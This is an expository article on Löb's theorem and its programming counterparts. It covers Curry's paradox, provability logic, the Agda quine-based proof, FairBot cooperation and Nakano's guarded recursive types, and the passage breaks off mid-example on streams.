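# Löb's rule in guarded recursion and program verification, and what it shows about self-trusting agents

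## Provability, proofs as programs, and what Löb's theorem says

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic that describes what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which axiomatizes the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. The theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if PA proves the conditional "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. Anyone who trusts PA's axioms will accept that conditional for every P. But PA proves the conditional only when it also proves P, so the conditional is never needed to prove P.

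The theorem matters to people who study artificial agents because it limits self-trust. An agent that acts only on what it can prove has trouble endorsing, in general, its own future proofs or those of a successor. Computer scientists routinely use a rule of the same form, with "P is provable" replaced by "P holds one step later", to define recursive programs and verify them. Both the theorem and the rule are based on a kind of self-referential sentence that goes back to the logician Haskell Curry's work of 1942.

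### Curry's paradox

Pick any claim X and let k be the sentence "if k is true, then X". The following argument appears to prove X.

1. Suppose that k is true.
2. Then, given what k means, if k is true, then X.
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give X.
4. The supposition led to X, so we may drop it and conclude: if k is true, then X.
5. Line 4 is k, word for word. So k is true.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give X.

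The same argument works for any X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) gives it for "time is infinite" and again for "all numbers are prime". Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, use it to prove that Santa Claus exists and then, with a second sentence, that he does not.

Unlike the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), the six-line argument in Curry's paradox does not use the word "not", so some repairs that only change the rules for negation do not block it. The argument needs two rules for "if". Modus ponens lets us infer B from "if A then B" and A, and conditional proof lets us conclude "if A then B" after deriving B from the supposition A. We must also be able to infer "k is true" from k, and k from "k is true". Some philosophers respond by weakening the rules for "if". For instance, they forbid using a supposition twice, as the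 argument does when it uses line 1 to reach both line 2 and line 3. Mathematicians have mostly kept the logic and given up the truth predicate. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent system of arithmetic with ordinary logic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so k is not a sentence of arithmetic.

### From "true" to "provable"

Arithmetic can define provability. Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so "p is the number of a correct proof of the formula with number x" becomes a statement about numbers that anyone can check by calculation. The notation □P stands for the sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P", where the proof is always in one given system.

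Self-reference survives the change too. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies, for every property that arithmetic can express, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". In particular there is a sentence L such that PA proves

L ↔ (□L → X).

This is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true", and it exists for every X. As far as anyone knows, PA does not prove that all numbers are prime, so one of the six lines must fail. Line 2 fails because supposing that L has a proof, unlike supposing that k is true, does not let us use the sentence itself unless we also have □L → L. That implication is an instance of the reflection principle, the schema □P → P, which expresses the claim that whatever the system proves is true. Line 5 still works, since a proof of L does give us □L.

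Without the gap in line 2, the system would be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relative of Curry's paradox, the paradox of the Knower, which uses a predicate that lets one infer A from "A is knowable" and "A is knowable" from a proof of A. A theory with such a predicate and a Curry-like sentence for it proves everything. A consistent system therefore cannot have the reflection principle for all P if its box behaves as a provability predicate should.

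How should it behave? Löb answered with three derivability conditions. Write T ⊢ P for "the system T proves P".

- If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. Whatever the system proves, it also proves to be provable. A proof is a finite object, and T can carry out the calculation that checks it.
- T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). The box distributes over implication: given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one writes them one after the other and adds a step of modus ponens.
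- T ⊢ □P → □□P. If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. Here T itself carries out the reasoning behind the first condition.

The first condition applies only to theorems. The stronger implication P → □P is false for some P, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a true sentence of arithmetic that has no proof in PA.

These conditions came out of Leon Henkin's 1952 question about whether the sentence H, which PA proves equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H), is provable. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is true and unprovable, but it is not intuitively clear whether Henkin's is provable. Georg Kreisel then built provability predicates that lead to different answers, as *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) briefly recounts. So the question had no definite answer until somebody said which predicates count as expressing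 provability. Löb isolated natural conditions that settle it, simplifying a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939.

### The theorem and its best-known consequence

Löb's theorem holds for any system T that satisfies the three conditions and has the diagonal lemma. As a rule it reads:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

T can also carry out the argument for this rule itself, which gives a formula that T proves for every P:

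□(□P → P) → □P.

One example of P is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves the Goldbach conjecture, then the conjecture holds" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. PA proves the corresponding conditional for 2 + 2 = 4, but this adds nothing because PA already proves the equation. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the conditional for 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. PA proves □H → H, because that is half of the equivalence that defines H, and so PA proves H.

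The formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic. Adding it to the basic modal logic, whose only assumptions about the box are distribution and the rule that theorems may be boxed, gives a logic called GL, for Gödel and Löb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves exactly those propositional principles about provability that PA proves whatever arithmetical sentences their letters stand for. GL therefore leaves out no law of this kind that might soften Löb's theorem.

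Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The negation of a sentence A amounts to A → ⊥, so □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to ¬□⊥, which states that T has no proof of a contradiction and is therefore consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then T proves ⊥. A system that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that one can teach the two results in either order, since Löb's theorem is also a straightforward extension of Gödel's.

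A different principle looks much like reflection and is easy to confuse with it: the rule that from a proof of □P one may infer P. Suppose that T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If T proves □P, then □P is true, so a proof of P exists, and T proves P. The rule adds no theorem to a sound system and does no harm there. (Consistency alone would not be enough. Add to PA the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem the enlarged system is consistent, yet it proves that it is itself inconsistent, and the rule would turn this into an actual contradiction.)

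The rule applies only once □P has been proved. The implication □P → P would also apply when □P is merely supposed, before anyone knows whether P has a proof. A reasoner needs this implication to rely on proofs that nobody has seen yet, but Löb's theorem rules out proving it in general. All of PA's theorems are true, so the rule is safe there for every P, but PA proves the implication only for the sentences that it proves outright. Most logics of knowledge, by contrast, include the axiom that whatever one knows is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it misguided to combine knowledge and formal provability in one modal system.

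### Propositions as types

Logic is linked to programming by a correspondence that Curry noticed in 1934 and William Howard worked out in 1969. In a typed programming language, each program has a type, which specifies the kind of data it produces. A program of type A → B is a function that takes data of type A and returns data of type B. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* describes the correspondence at three levels: propositions correspond to types, proofs of a proposition to programs of the corresponding type, and simplifying a proof to running the program.

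A proof of "A implies B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it is a function of type A → B. Modus ponens applies a function to an argument, and conditional proof defines a function. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a label recording which. A contradiction corresponds to the empty type, which has no values. To prove a proposition is to write a program of the corresponding type, and programmers call a type inhabited if such a program exists.

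In terms of programs, a value of type □P is the source code of a program of type P, represented as a syntax tree rather than as a number, as in Gödel's coding of proofs. A function of type □P → P takes source code and runs it, so it is an interpreter, as Gross and colleagues observe. They conclude that a language in which every program terminates, and for which Löb's theorem holds, cannot contain an interpreter for itself. Such an interpreter would have to work at every type, including the empty type ⊥, and Gödel's theorem rules out a function of type □⊥ → ⊥.

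### Why recursion needs a restriction

The correspondence holds only for programs that terminate. To see why, consider how languages provide recursion, the definition of a function in terms of itself. The most general device is a fixed-point operator, usually called Y, with the type

(A → A) → A

for every type A, and with the behaviour Y f = f (Y f). The factorial function is an example. We write a function f that takes a would-be factorial function as its argument and returns a better one, which gives 1 for the input 0 and otherwise multiplies n by the result of the supplied function at n − 1. Then Y f is the factorial, and each recursive call unfolds Y once more.

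The identity function returns its argument unchanged and has type A → A for every type A, so applying Y to it gives a program, Y(identity), of type A. Since A was arbitrary, every type now has a program, including the empty type, and if we read types as propositions, we have proved everything. When run, Y(identity) unfolds to identity(Y(identity)), then to Y(identity) again, and so on without end, so it never returns a value of type A.

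This is Curry's paradox again, and the match is exact if the language allows a type D with D = D → A, the counterpart of a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence, then A". Given x of type D, we can also treat x as a function from D to A and apply it to itself, so x(x) has type A (lines 1 to 3). The function δ that sends x to x(x) therefore has type D → A (line 4), and hence also type D (line 5), so δ(δ) has type A (line 6). When we run δ(δ), the first step produces δ(δ) again.

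Such types are fine as descriptions of programs. Nakano (2017), in *A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications*, notes that unrestricted recursive types have a non-trivial model, on which researchers have based type systems for object-oriented languages. But if one also reads the types as logical formulas, the self-reference leads to a contradiction. A language designer has to choose whether to allow general recursion. As Wadler explains, a typed language with general recursion can express every computable function, but no procedure decides which of its programs halt. If the designer leaves general recursion out, every program halts, but some computable functions can't be written in the language.

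Most type theories that serve as logics leave out general recursion. Every program must then somehow contain its own proof of termination, as Kavvos (2017) explains intuitively in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*. Capretta, in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, calls this requirement a serious limitation compared with ordinary functional programming. The limitation is milder than it may sound. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) shows that System F, a small typed language in which every program terminates, can still express every function defined by iteration over data such as numbers, lists or trees. But the requirement excludes servers that ought to run forever, as well as definitions that do terminate but are hard to prove terminating.

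Agda and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are proof assistants built on this correspondence. A user states a proposition as a type and supplies a program, and the software checks that the program has that type. Both also require recursive definitions to pass a check that rules out the endless loops just described.

Nakano kept Y but restricted its type. The type ▷A describes data of type A that becomes available one step later. An operator of type (▷A → A) → A accepts only functions that delay using their argument. This excludes the identity function, which would have to return immediately a value that it receives only later. As a logical principle, (▷P → P) → P means that to prove P, it is enough to prove P assuming that P holds one step later. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, this principle is a variant of Löb's formula, but the assumptions about ▷ are usually quite different from those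 about □.

Proving either □P → P or ▷P → P thus yields P. This is a severe restriction for a reasoner who hoped to have □P → P for every P in advance, as a general licence to rely on proofs. A programmer wants no such licence and proves ▷P → P for a particular P in order to obtain that P.

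## Proving Löb's theorem with a program that contains its own code

If proofs are programs, a system that reasons about its own proofs is a language whose programs work on source code in the same language. *Löb's Theorem*, by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, uses this idea to prove the theorem in Agda. The proof depends on a quine, a program or type that contains a quotation of its own code. In the code repository, *lob*, Gross dates the start of the work to a June 2015 workshop on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He lists the paper among his *Drafts* as a submission to a 2016 conference on functional programming.

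### From a Python quine to a type

The following Python program prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it.

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The string T is a template for the whole program, with a hole, written %s, where the template itself belongs. (The \n is a line break, and %% turns into a single % when Python fills the hole.) The function repr puts quotation marks around a string, so T % repr(T) puts a quoted copy of the template into the template's own hole, producing the full text of the program. A template that contained a full copy of itself would be infinitely long, so T contains a hole instead, which the program fills when it runs.

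Suppose Python had a function □ that takes the text of a type and returns the type of source code for programs of that type. If we replace print with □ in the quine, the program computes a type φ, which is the type of source code for programs of type φ. This is Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability. If we also add "→ X" to the template, we get a type φ that amounts to □φ → X, or "if this type has a proof, then X". This type has the same role as the sentence L that the diagonal lemma gives us in arithmetic.

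The quine also shows computationally why self-reference works with "provable" and fails with "true". Curry's original sentence would need a function Eval that takes the text of a type and returns the type. To compute φ, Python would then have to evaluate a text that begins by calling Eval on that same text, so it would never finish. □ avoids this because it uses the text only to pick out a type and never runs it.

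### Syntax trees that carry their types

Python has no such function □, so Gross and colleagues define a small language inside Agda that has one. The datatype Type contains the syntax trees of the small language's types, and for each such type X, Term X contains the syntax trees of the programs that have type X. The type is an index of the tree, meaning that it is part of the definition of which trees are allowed. An ill-typed program therefore has no tree, so trees don't need a separate check that they are well formed.

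The small language also has its own type □X, for the source code of programs of type X. A value of Term X is a proof of X in the small language, so its existence corresponds to T ⊢ X, while the type □X is the small language's formula for the statement that such a proof exists.

To show that the small language is consistent, Gross and colleagues write an interpretation function that maps each of its types to an Agda type and each of its programs to an Agda value of the corresponding type. Function types become Agda function types, ⊥ becomes Agda's empty type, and □X becomes Term X, a type of syntax trees. If the small language had a program of type ⊥, the interpretation function would turn it into a value of Agda's empty type. So the small language is consistent if Agda is, which is what soundness relative to Agda means.

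The interpretation function is an interpreter for the small language. It is written in Agda, not in the small language itself, and Agda checks that it always terminates.

### Löb's theorem as an extra constructor

The shortest encoding takes 12 lines. Its language has function types, the type □X, and only one way of building programs, a constructor called Löb that turns any program f of type □X → X into a program Löb f of type X. The language therefore assumes Löb's theorem rather than deriving it, and we still have to prove that the language is consistent.

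The interpretation function must therefore assign a value to Löb f. The value of f is an Agda function that takes a syntax tree from Term X and returns a value of X's interpretation. To use it, we need some tree in Term X, and Löb f is one. So Gross and colleagues define

value of Löb f = (value of f) applied to the tree Löb f.

Agda accepts this, although it looks circular. To find the value of Löb f, Agda evaluates the smaller tree f and passes in the tree Löb f as data, without evaluating it.

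The 12 lines show that adding the constructor Löb keeps any formalization of type theory consistent if it has a syntax for types, a syntax for programs indexed over those types, and a local interpretation function. An interpretation function is local if it handles each construct without a case analysis on the construct's parts. It follows that no further constructors of this kind can contradict Löb's theorem, as long as they are consistent.

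The constructor in the 12 lines assumes Löb's theorem, so they do not derive it from anything weaker. They also do not show that every typed language obeys the theorem. The language has no programs, because its only constructor needs an existing program to start from. Gross and colleagues fix this in a slightly larger version, which adds ⊥ and a type ⊤ with exactly one value.

### Deriving the theorem from a quine

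The next encoding removes the constructor Löb and assumes a quine instead. Let F be a type with a hole that takes the code of a type. The constructor Quine forms a type Quine F, and two further constructors convert programs of this type into programs of type F(⌜Quine F⌝) and back. The corner brackets stand for quotation, so F(⌜Quine F⌝) is F with the code of Quine F in its hole. The interpretation function gives both types the same meaning, so both conversions become the identity function in Agda.

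The language must also be able to quote a finished program, apply one quoted program to another, and add a second layer of quotation to code that is already quoted. These three operations match Löb's derivability conditions.

Now let f be a program of type □X → X. The aim is to build a program of type X.

1. Let H be the quine for "□(…) → X". Then H is interchangeable with □H → X, and we have two conversion programs: fromH of type H → (□H → X), and toH of type (□H → X) → H.
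2. Write a program g of type □H → □X. It receives the code q of some program of type H. It applies the quotation of fromH to q, which gives the code of a program of type □H → X. That program needs an argument of type □H, and q is one, so g quotes q a second time and supplies the result. This gives the code of a program of type X.
3. Compose g with f. Since g goes from □H to □X, and f from □X to X, the composite has type □H → X.
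4. Apply toH to the composite. Call the result h. It has type H.
5. Apply fromH to h, which gives a program of type □H → X, and apply that program to ⌜h⌝, the quotation of h. The result has type X.

The proof uses the assumption f only at step 3. In Curry's paradox, supposing that k is true leads directly to X, but here we suppose only that we have the code of a proof of H. The same reasoning, carried out on quoted code, gives us the code of a proof of X, and f takes us from that code to X itself. If a language had f for every X, this proof would derive every X, just as Curry's paradox does.

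It is also worth working out what the finished program computes. Call it p. By step 5, p is fromH(h) applied to ⌜h⌝. The two conversions cancel in the interpretation, so this amounts to f(g(⌜h⌝)). By step 2, g(⌜h⌝) is the code of "fromH(h) applied to ⌜h⌝", and that is the code of p. So

p = f(⌜p⌝).

The function f receives the source code of the program that contains it. The quine produces the same equation for the value of Löb f that the 12-line encoding stipulated. The derivation takes about a hundred lines of Agda, much of it for moving types between contexts.

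H is still a self-referential sentence, as in the textbook proof. A later forum post, *Open technical problem*, asks for a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself instead of using such a sentence, arguing that this would be easier to explain. The Agda proof does not meet that request because it uses H.

### Building the quine from quotation alone

The remaining encoding drops the constructor Quine and builds the quine from a template, as the Python program does. This works in Python because the template and its quoted copy are both strings. In a typed language, the template is a type with a hole, and the hole must itself have a type. The quoted template goes into the hole, so the hole must accept the code of a type with a hole. The hole in that second type must also accept the code of a type with a hole, and so on, so we can never finish writing out the template's type in full.

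Arithmetic avoids this by giving up types. Gödel numbers are all numbers, so any number can go into the hole, and the proof deals later with which numbers code well-formed formulas. Gross and colleagues keep the types and hide the infinite part by packaging each type that has a hole with a description of that hole. All packages have the same type, whatever they contain, so "a hole that accepts a package" is a finite description. Programmers call this boxing, which is unrelated to the provability box.

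This requires a check whenever the program opens a package. The program compares the description of the hole with the one it expects. If they match, it uses the type from the package, and otherwise it returns a dummy type. In this construction they always match, so any dummy type will do.

Besides function types, the construction needs packages, a way to test whether a hole is of the expected kind, syntax trees for all of these, and a function that adds a layer of quotation to any syntax tree. Gross and colleagues claim that Löb's theorem is provable in any formalization of dependent type theory (in which types can mention values) that has these ingredients. They only sketch this version and leave the code to a supplement. It still takes the quotation function and the type of syntax trees as primitives. A full treatment would build both out of ordinary data types, which they leave to future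 work.

### Why no total language can interpret itself

Once the language has ⊤ and ⊥, four corollaries take one line of Agda each. The language is sound, because the interpretation function would turn a program of type ⊥ into a value of Agda's empty type. It is not empty, since it has a program of type ⊤. It is incomplete in Gödel's sense, because Löb's theorem would convert any program of type □⊥ → ⊥ into a program of type ⊥. It therefore has no self-interpreter, since one would have to include a program of type □⊥ → ⊥. Agda checks all four results for the language that assumes Löb's theorem. It also checks the first three for the language that derives the theorem from a quine, but the paper does not state the fourth for that language.

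If f is an interpreter, which takes code and runs it, then the program p = f(⌜p⌝) runs its own code, which runs the same code again, and never returns a value. At some types, though, a function from code to values is harmless. A function of type □⊤ → ⊤ can ignore its argument and return the one value of ⊤, just as PA proves the reflection principle for 2 + 2 = 4.

Soundness and incompleteness together mean that Agda proves something about the small language that the small language cannot prove about itself. Gross and colleagues call such statements true but inadmissible, because they can be proved from outside the language but make it inconsistent if added to it. This matters in practice to users of proof assistants, who sometimes write programs that construct proofs by manipulating quoted proofs, and who may want a syntax that can quote every valid proof. No fixed syntax that can represent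 itself can do this, because the proof of its own consistency always lies outside it.

A published program seems to contradict the result about interpreters. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg presented a self-interpreter for Fω, an extension of System F in which every program still terminates. According to Gross and colleagues, this is no counterexample because the Fω encoding has no separate syntax for types. It indexes syntax trees directly by the types of the language in which one writes the encoding. In that setting there are two ways to state Löb's theorem as a constructor, and neither works:

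- □(□X → X) → □X. Here the definition of the data type □ uses □ itself to the left of an arrow. Agda rejects such definitions, which in general would permit types like the D = D → A of Curry's paradox.
- □(X → X) → □X. To interpret this constructor, one needs a way of getting a value of X from any function of type X → X. That is the fixed-point operator Y, which makes every type inhabited.

So the impossibility result covers languages that represent their own types as well as their programs, which the Fω encoding does not do. Gross and colleagues give this explanation in a footnote, based on private conversations with Brown, and do not formalize it.

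### FairBot

The same paper also uses Löb's theorem to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison, and if both betray, each spends two. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal. Barasz and colleagues (2014) had let programs play this game after reading each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If A has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □A → A follows from FairBot's design. By Löb's theorem, A is then provable, so FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Gross and colleagues check a version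 of this in Agda for two sentences, deriving both A and B from □A → B and □B → A. For this they use a simplified language that takes Löb's theorem as an axiom and has no general type of all such players. The main text defines that type, as a quine, but leaves the proof of cooperation there to the reader.

### Other programs with the same type

By Kleene's second recursion theorem in computability theory, for every program f there is a program p that behaves like f applied to p's source code, or p = f(⌜p⌝). Kavvos (2021) observes in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom* that this theorem becomes Löb's rule when types are added. If p has type A, its source code has type □A, so f must have type □A → A. Kavvos calls this kind of recursion intensional. It gives a function a full copy of its own code, whereas ordinary recursion, p = f(p), gives it access to its own values.

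He builds a small language around this idea. Its recursive programs have the form "fix z in M", where z stands for code of type □A and M has type A. Running the program replaces z in M with the quoted text of the whole program. One of his examples is a computer virus. It uses a routine "infect", which takes a piece of viral code and a file and returns the file either unchanged or infected. The program "fix z in infect(z)" is then a virus that can copy its own code into other files.

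Unlike the languages of Gross and colleagues, Kavvos's language also has an interpreter, eval, of type □A → A for every type A. The program "fix z in eval(z)" therefore has every type, and it runs itself forever. If the language is read as a logic, every proposition is provable. Kavvos accepts this because he cares about the computations and uses types only to prevent basic errors, and he compares his language with ordinary languages that include Y. He proves that the results of a computation do not depend on the order of its steps, so the language's equations do not make all programs equal. This holds even though programs can inspect code, for example to test whether an expression has finished computing, provided that they inspect only complete programs.

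These two designs make opposite choices. A language with Löb's rule can have termination and a consistent logic, or an interpreter for every type, but not both.

In *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*, Piponi (2006) picks a theorem, writes down the corresponding type in the programming language Haskell, and looks for a function of that type. For Löb's theorem he reads □ as a container of data, such as a list, so the function turns a container of functions of type □X → X into a container of values of type X. In a spreadsheet, for example, each cell holds a formula, which is a function from the completed sheet to that cell's value, and Piponi's function computes the completed sheet from the formulas. Haskell calculates a value only when it is needed, so this works if every chain of references between cells eventually ends. The program can loop if a cell refers to itself or two cells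 refer to each other.

Piponi's function does not involve provability, and Haskell allows general recursion, so a function of this type is not evidence for a theorem. If the container just holds a single value, the type becomes (X → X) → X, which is the type of Y. Kavvos notes that erasing the box from Löb's rule has the same effect. The blog post *lobs theorem is almost y combinator* (2016) describes the standard proof of Löb's theorem as almost a derivation of Y. Y gives f the finished value of p, whereas Löb's theorem gives f only the code of p. Whether this difference prevents a loop depends on what f can do with code.

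### Provability predicates in arithmetic

The Agda languages have quotation built in, which makes the derivability conditions easy to satisfy. In arithmetic, one has to construct the provability predicate out of numbers and prove that it satisfies the conditions. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) distinguish two standards for such a predicate. An external predicate only has to identify the provable sentences correctly, so that T ⊢ P exactly when T ⊢ □P. An internal predicate must satisfy all three derivability conditions, so that T also proves implications about provability. Löb's theorem requires an internal predicate and fails for some external ones.

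External predicates are easy to define if one adds an axiom to Rocq saying that PA can represent every function on the natural numbers. Bailitis and colleagues use this axiom to give short proofs of the diagonal lemma, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and Tarski's theorem. They had hoped for an equally short proof of Löb's theorem, but they conclude that there is none. In their June 2025 talk, they illustrate why with the formula that the axiom supplies for the function that adds 1. For each number n, such as 5 or 17, PA proves that the formula relates n to n + 1, but it need not prove the general statement "for all x, the formula relates x to x + 1". The derivability conditions need this kind of general reasoning inside the system.

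Their Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore assumes the three conditions. They have also defined a candidate for an internal predicate. Because a proof is a list of formulas, they defined it in a version of PA with added symbols for list operations. They have proved that it satisfies the first condition and that the box distributes over implication, which alone took about 400 lines. The third condition, □P → □□P, remains unproved in Rocq. Lawrence Paulson had already built an internal predicate for a theory of finite sets in the proof assistant Isabelle, and Bailitis needed only about 100 more lines there to prove Löb's theorem with no extra axioms.

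Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe a construction within arithmetic itself, done in the proof assistant Lean. They prove that the standard provability predicate satisfies all three conditions, and derive Gödel's second theorem, Löb's theorem and Solovay's theorem about GL from them. They finished the proof of Gödel's second theorem in September 2024 and that of Solovay's theorem in April 2025, and as far as they know, nobody had done either entirely within arithmetic before. To keep the work manageable, they usually show that a statement holds in every structure that satisfies the weak system's axioms, then use the completeness theorem of first-order logic to conclude that the system proves it, rather than writing out a derivation in the system.

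## Nakano's calculus: typing recursion with a delay

In Nakano's calculus, a program receives its own value one step late, rather than its own quoted source code as in Löb's theorem. In *A Modality for Recursion*, Nakano (2000) wanted to type programs whose types refer to themselves, namely fixed-point combinators such as Y and objects with binary methods, which are operations that take another object of the same kind. The type systems that accepted such programs also allowed a program that loops forever to have any type, so a program's type was no evidence that it would ever produce anything.

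### Two ways to add numbers

Nakano's later paper, *A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications*, illustrates the problem with objects that represent natural numbers. Each object has two parts. One is either a marker for zero or the object's predecessor, and the other is a method that takes a second number object and returns the sum. If we leave out which number each object represents, the type is

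N = (Unit + N) × (N → N).

Here × forms pairs, + means a choice between two types, and Unit has a single value, which marks zero. The N to the left of the arrow is called a negative self-reference. Many logical systems forbid these, with some reason. The blog post *Discussing “A modality for recursion”* points out that no set S satisfies even the simple equation S = S → Bool, where Bool has two elements.

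Zero's addition method returns its argument unchanged. The object for x + 1 adds y by computing x + (y + 1). It can do this by calling x's addition method on y + 1, or by calling the addition method of y + 1 on x. Both seem to meet the same specification, since each takes two number objects and should return their sum.

To compute 1 + 0 in the first version, the method of 1 calls zero's method on 1, which returns 1. In the second version, the method of 1 calls the method of 1 on 0, which repeats the original call, so the program loops. Replacing one adder with another of the same type has therefore broken a working program. Nakano concluded that the two adders need different types, and that the type of number objects must change to allow this.

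### The rules for delays

Nakano's solution was a type constructor that delays data by one step. He called it the approximation modality and wrote it •. It is now usually called "later", as *Multimodal Dependent Type Theory* (2020) notes, and written ▷.

The rules for ▷ are mostly rules of subtyping. We write A ≤ B if every program of type A also has type B.

- A ≤ ▷A. Whatever is available now is also available later.
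- ▷(A → B) is the same type as ▷A → ▷B. If a function and its argument both arrive one step from now, so does the result.
- A recursive type is the same as its definition written out once. The definition is legal only if it is guarded, meaning that every reference to the type itself stands under a ▷.

So S = ▷S → Bool and S = ▷(S → Bool) are legal, but S = S → Bool is not. Nakano also permits an unguarded self-reference where it doesn't affect the type's meaning. A guarded definition can contain any number of negative self-references. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) stresses that each guarded definition has exactly one solution, up to equivalence, and that Nakano compared this with a fixed-point theorem in provability logic.

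One legal definition is T = ▷T, the type of data that is always one more step away. Nakano writes it ⊤, but it will be called Any here because every program has this type, so having it guarantees nothing about the program.

The typing rules for variables, functions and application are the usual ones, with subtyping added. No general rule leads from ▷A to A, but a restricted rule removes one delay from a program's type and the types of all its free variables at once. If a program has type ▷A when its free variables have types ▷B, ▷C and so on, then it has type A when they have types B, C and so on. A program of type ▷A with no free variables therefore has type A. This resembles the harmless rule for provability that infers P from a proof of □P. Neither rule yields the corresponding implication, ▷A → A or □P → P.

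The left-to-right direction of the equation ▷(A → B) = ▷A → ▷B is a standard principle of modal logic, but the converse holds only because the steps form a single line without branches. Nakano showed in 2017 that without the converse, a program may lose its type when we replace a variable by an expression of the same type. In 2000 he had conjectured that two of his systems allowed such replacements and kept types stable during evaluation. He withdrew the conjecture in the 2017 paper, adding that the main results of 2000 are unaffected.

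With these rules, the number objects can have a guarded type, for instance

N = (Unit + ▷N) × (▷N → ▷N).

In the recursive definition of the successor function, the function is available only later, so it has type ▷(N → N), which equals ▷N → ▷N. The argument y of the addition method has type ▷N, so y + 1 does too. The first adder passes y + 1 to the method of x, which is available now and accepts a delayed argument. The result has type ▷N, as required. The second adder uses the method of y + 1, which is available only one step later. That method's result is therefore delayed by two steps and has type ▷▷N, so the type system rejects the definition.

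### Typing Curry's combinator

The fixed-point operator Y need not be built into the language. Curry's version is the program

λf. (λx. f(x x)) (λx. f(x x)),

where λx. M is the function that sends x to M, and x x is x applied to itself. To type it, let X be any type and define

R = ▷R → X.

This is Curry's sentence "if this sentence is true, then X" with a delay on the self-reference, which makes the definition legal. The subterms then have the following types.

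| Line | Subterm | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | ▷X → X | assumption |
| 2 | x | ▷R | assumption |
| 3 | x, as the function in x x | ▷▷R → ▷X | line 2: write out R, then distribute ▷ over the arrow |
| 4 | x, as the argument in x x | ▷▷R | line 2, with the subtyping step ▷R ≤ ▷▷R |
| 5 | x x | ▷X | line 3 applied to line 4 |
| 6 | f(x x) | X | line 1 applied to line 5 |
| 7 | λx. f(x x) | ▷R → X | lines 2 and 6 |
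| 8 | λx. f(x x), as the argument | ▷R | line 7 is R by definition; then the subtyping step R ≤ ▷R |
| 9 | (λx. f(x x)) (λx. f(x x)) | X | line 7 applied to line 8 |
| 10 | the whole program | (▷X → X) → X | lines 1 and 9 |

Read as a proposition, the type in line 10 is the strong Löb axiom. The calculus derives it from guarded recursive types, much as the longer Agda proof derives Löb's theorem from a quine instead of assuming it. Other programs also have this type, including Alan Turing's fixed-point combinator. A programmer can use any of these programs knowing only its type.

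The derivation moves from a delayed type to an undelayed one only at line 6, by applying f. If we leave f out and try to type the looping program (λx. x x)(λx. x x) at X, line 5 still gives x x the type ▷X, so λx. x x has type ▷R → ▷X. To count as an R, it would need the type ▷R → X, and nothing turns ▷X into X.

If we instead erase every ▷, the derivation fails only at the definition, which becomes R = R → X and is not guarded. If this definition were allowed, all ten lines would be valid and would give Y its unrestricted type (X → X) → X, which makes every type inhabited.

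The identity function does not have type ▷X → X for arbitrary X, because subtyping can add delays to a type variable but cannot remove them. The restricted rule for removing delays cannot give it this type either, because it would also change the argument's type from ▷X to X. The only exception is Any, which equals ▷Any. If the identity function had type ▷A → A for some other type A, the looping program Y(identity) would have type A, which Nakano's convergence theorem rules out.

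### What a type guarantees about evaluation

In the 2017 paper's system, evaluating a program never changes its type. Nakano also proves three results about convergence by interpreting each type as a set of programs that shrinks from step to step.

- Every program with a type other than Any has a head normal form. Evaluation eventually settles its outermost shape, though some of its parts may still loop.
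- If Any does not occur positively in the type, the parts also reach such a form, and so do their parts, at every depth.
- If the type contains no ▷ at all, evaluation can finish completely.

The second result applies to Y, but the third does not. Y's full evaluation is the infinite expression λf. f(f(f(…))), and any finite portion of that expression appears after finitely many steps. This property, called productivity, is what we want from a server or an infinite stream of data.

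The type of streams of integers is Stream = Int × ▷Stream: the first element is available now and the rest later. The stream of natural numbers can be defined by

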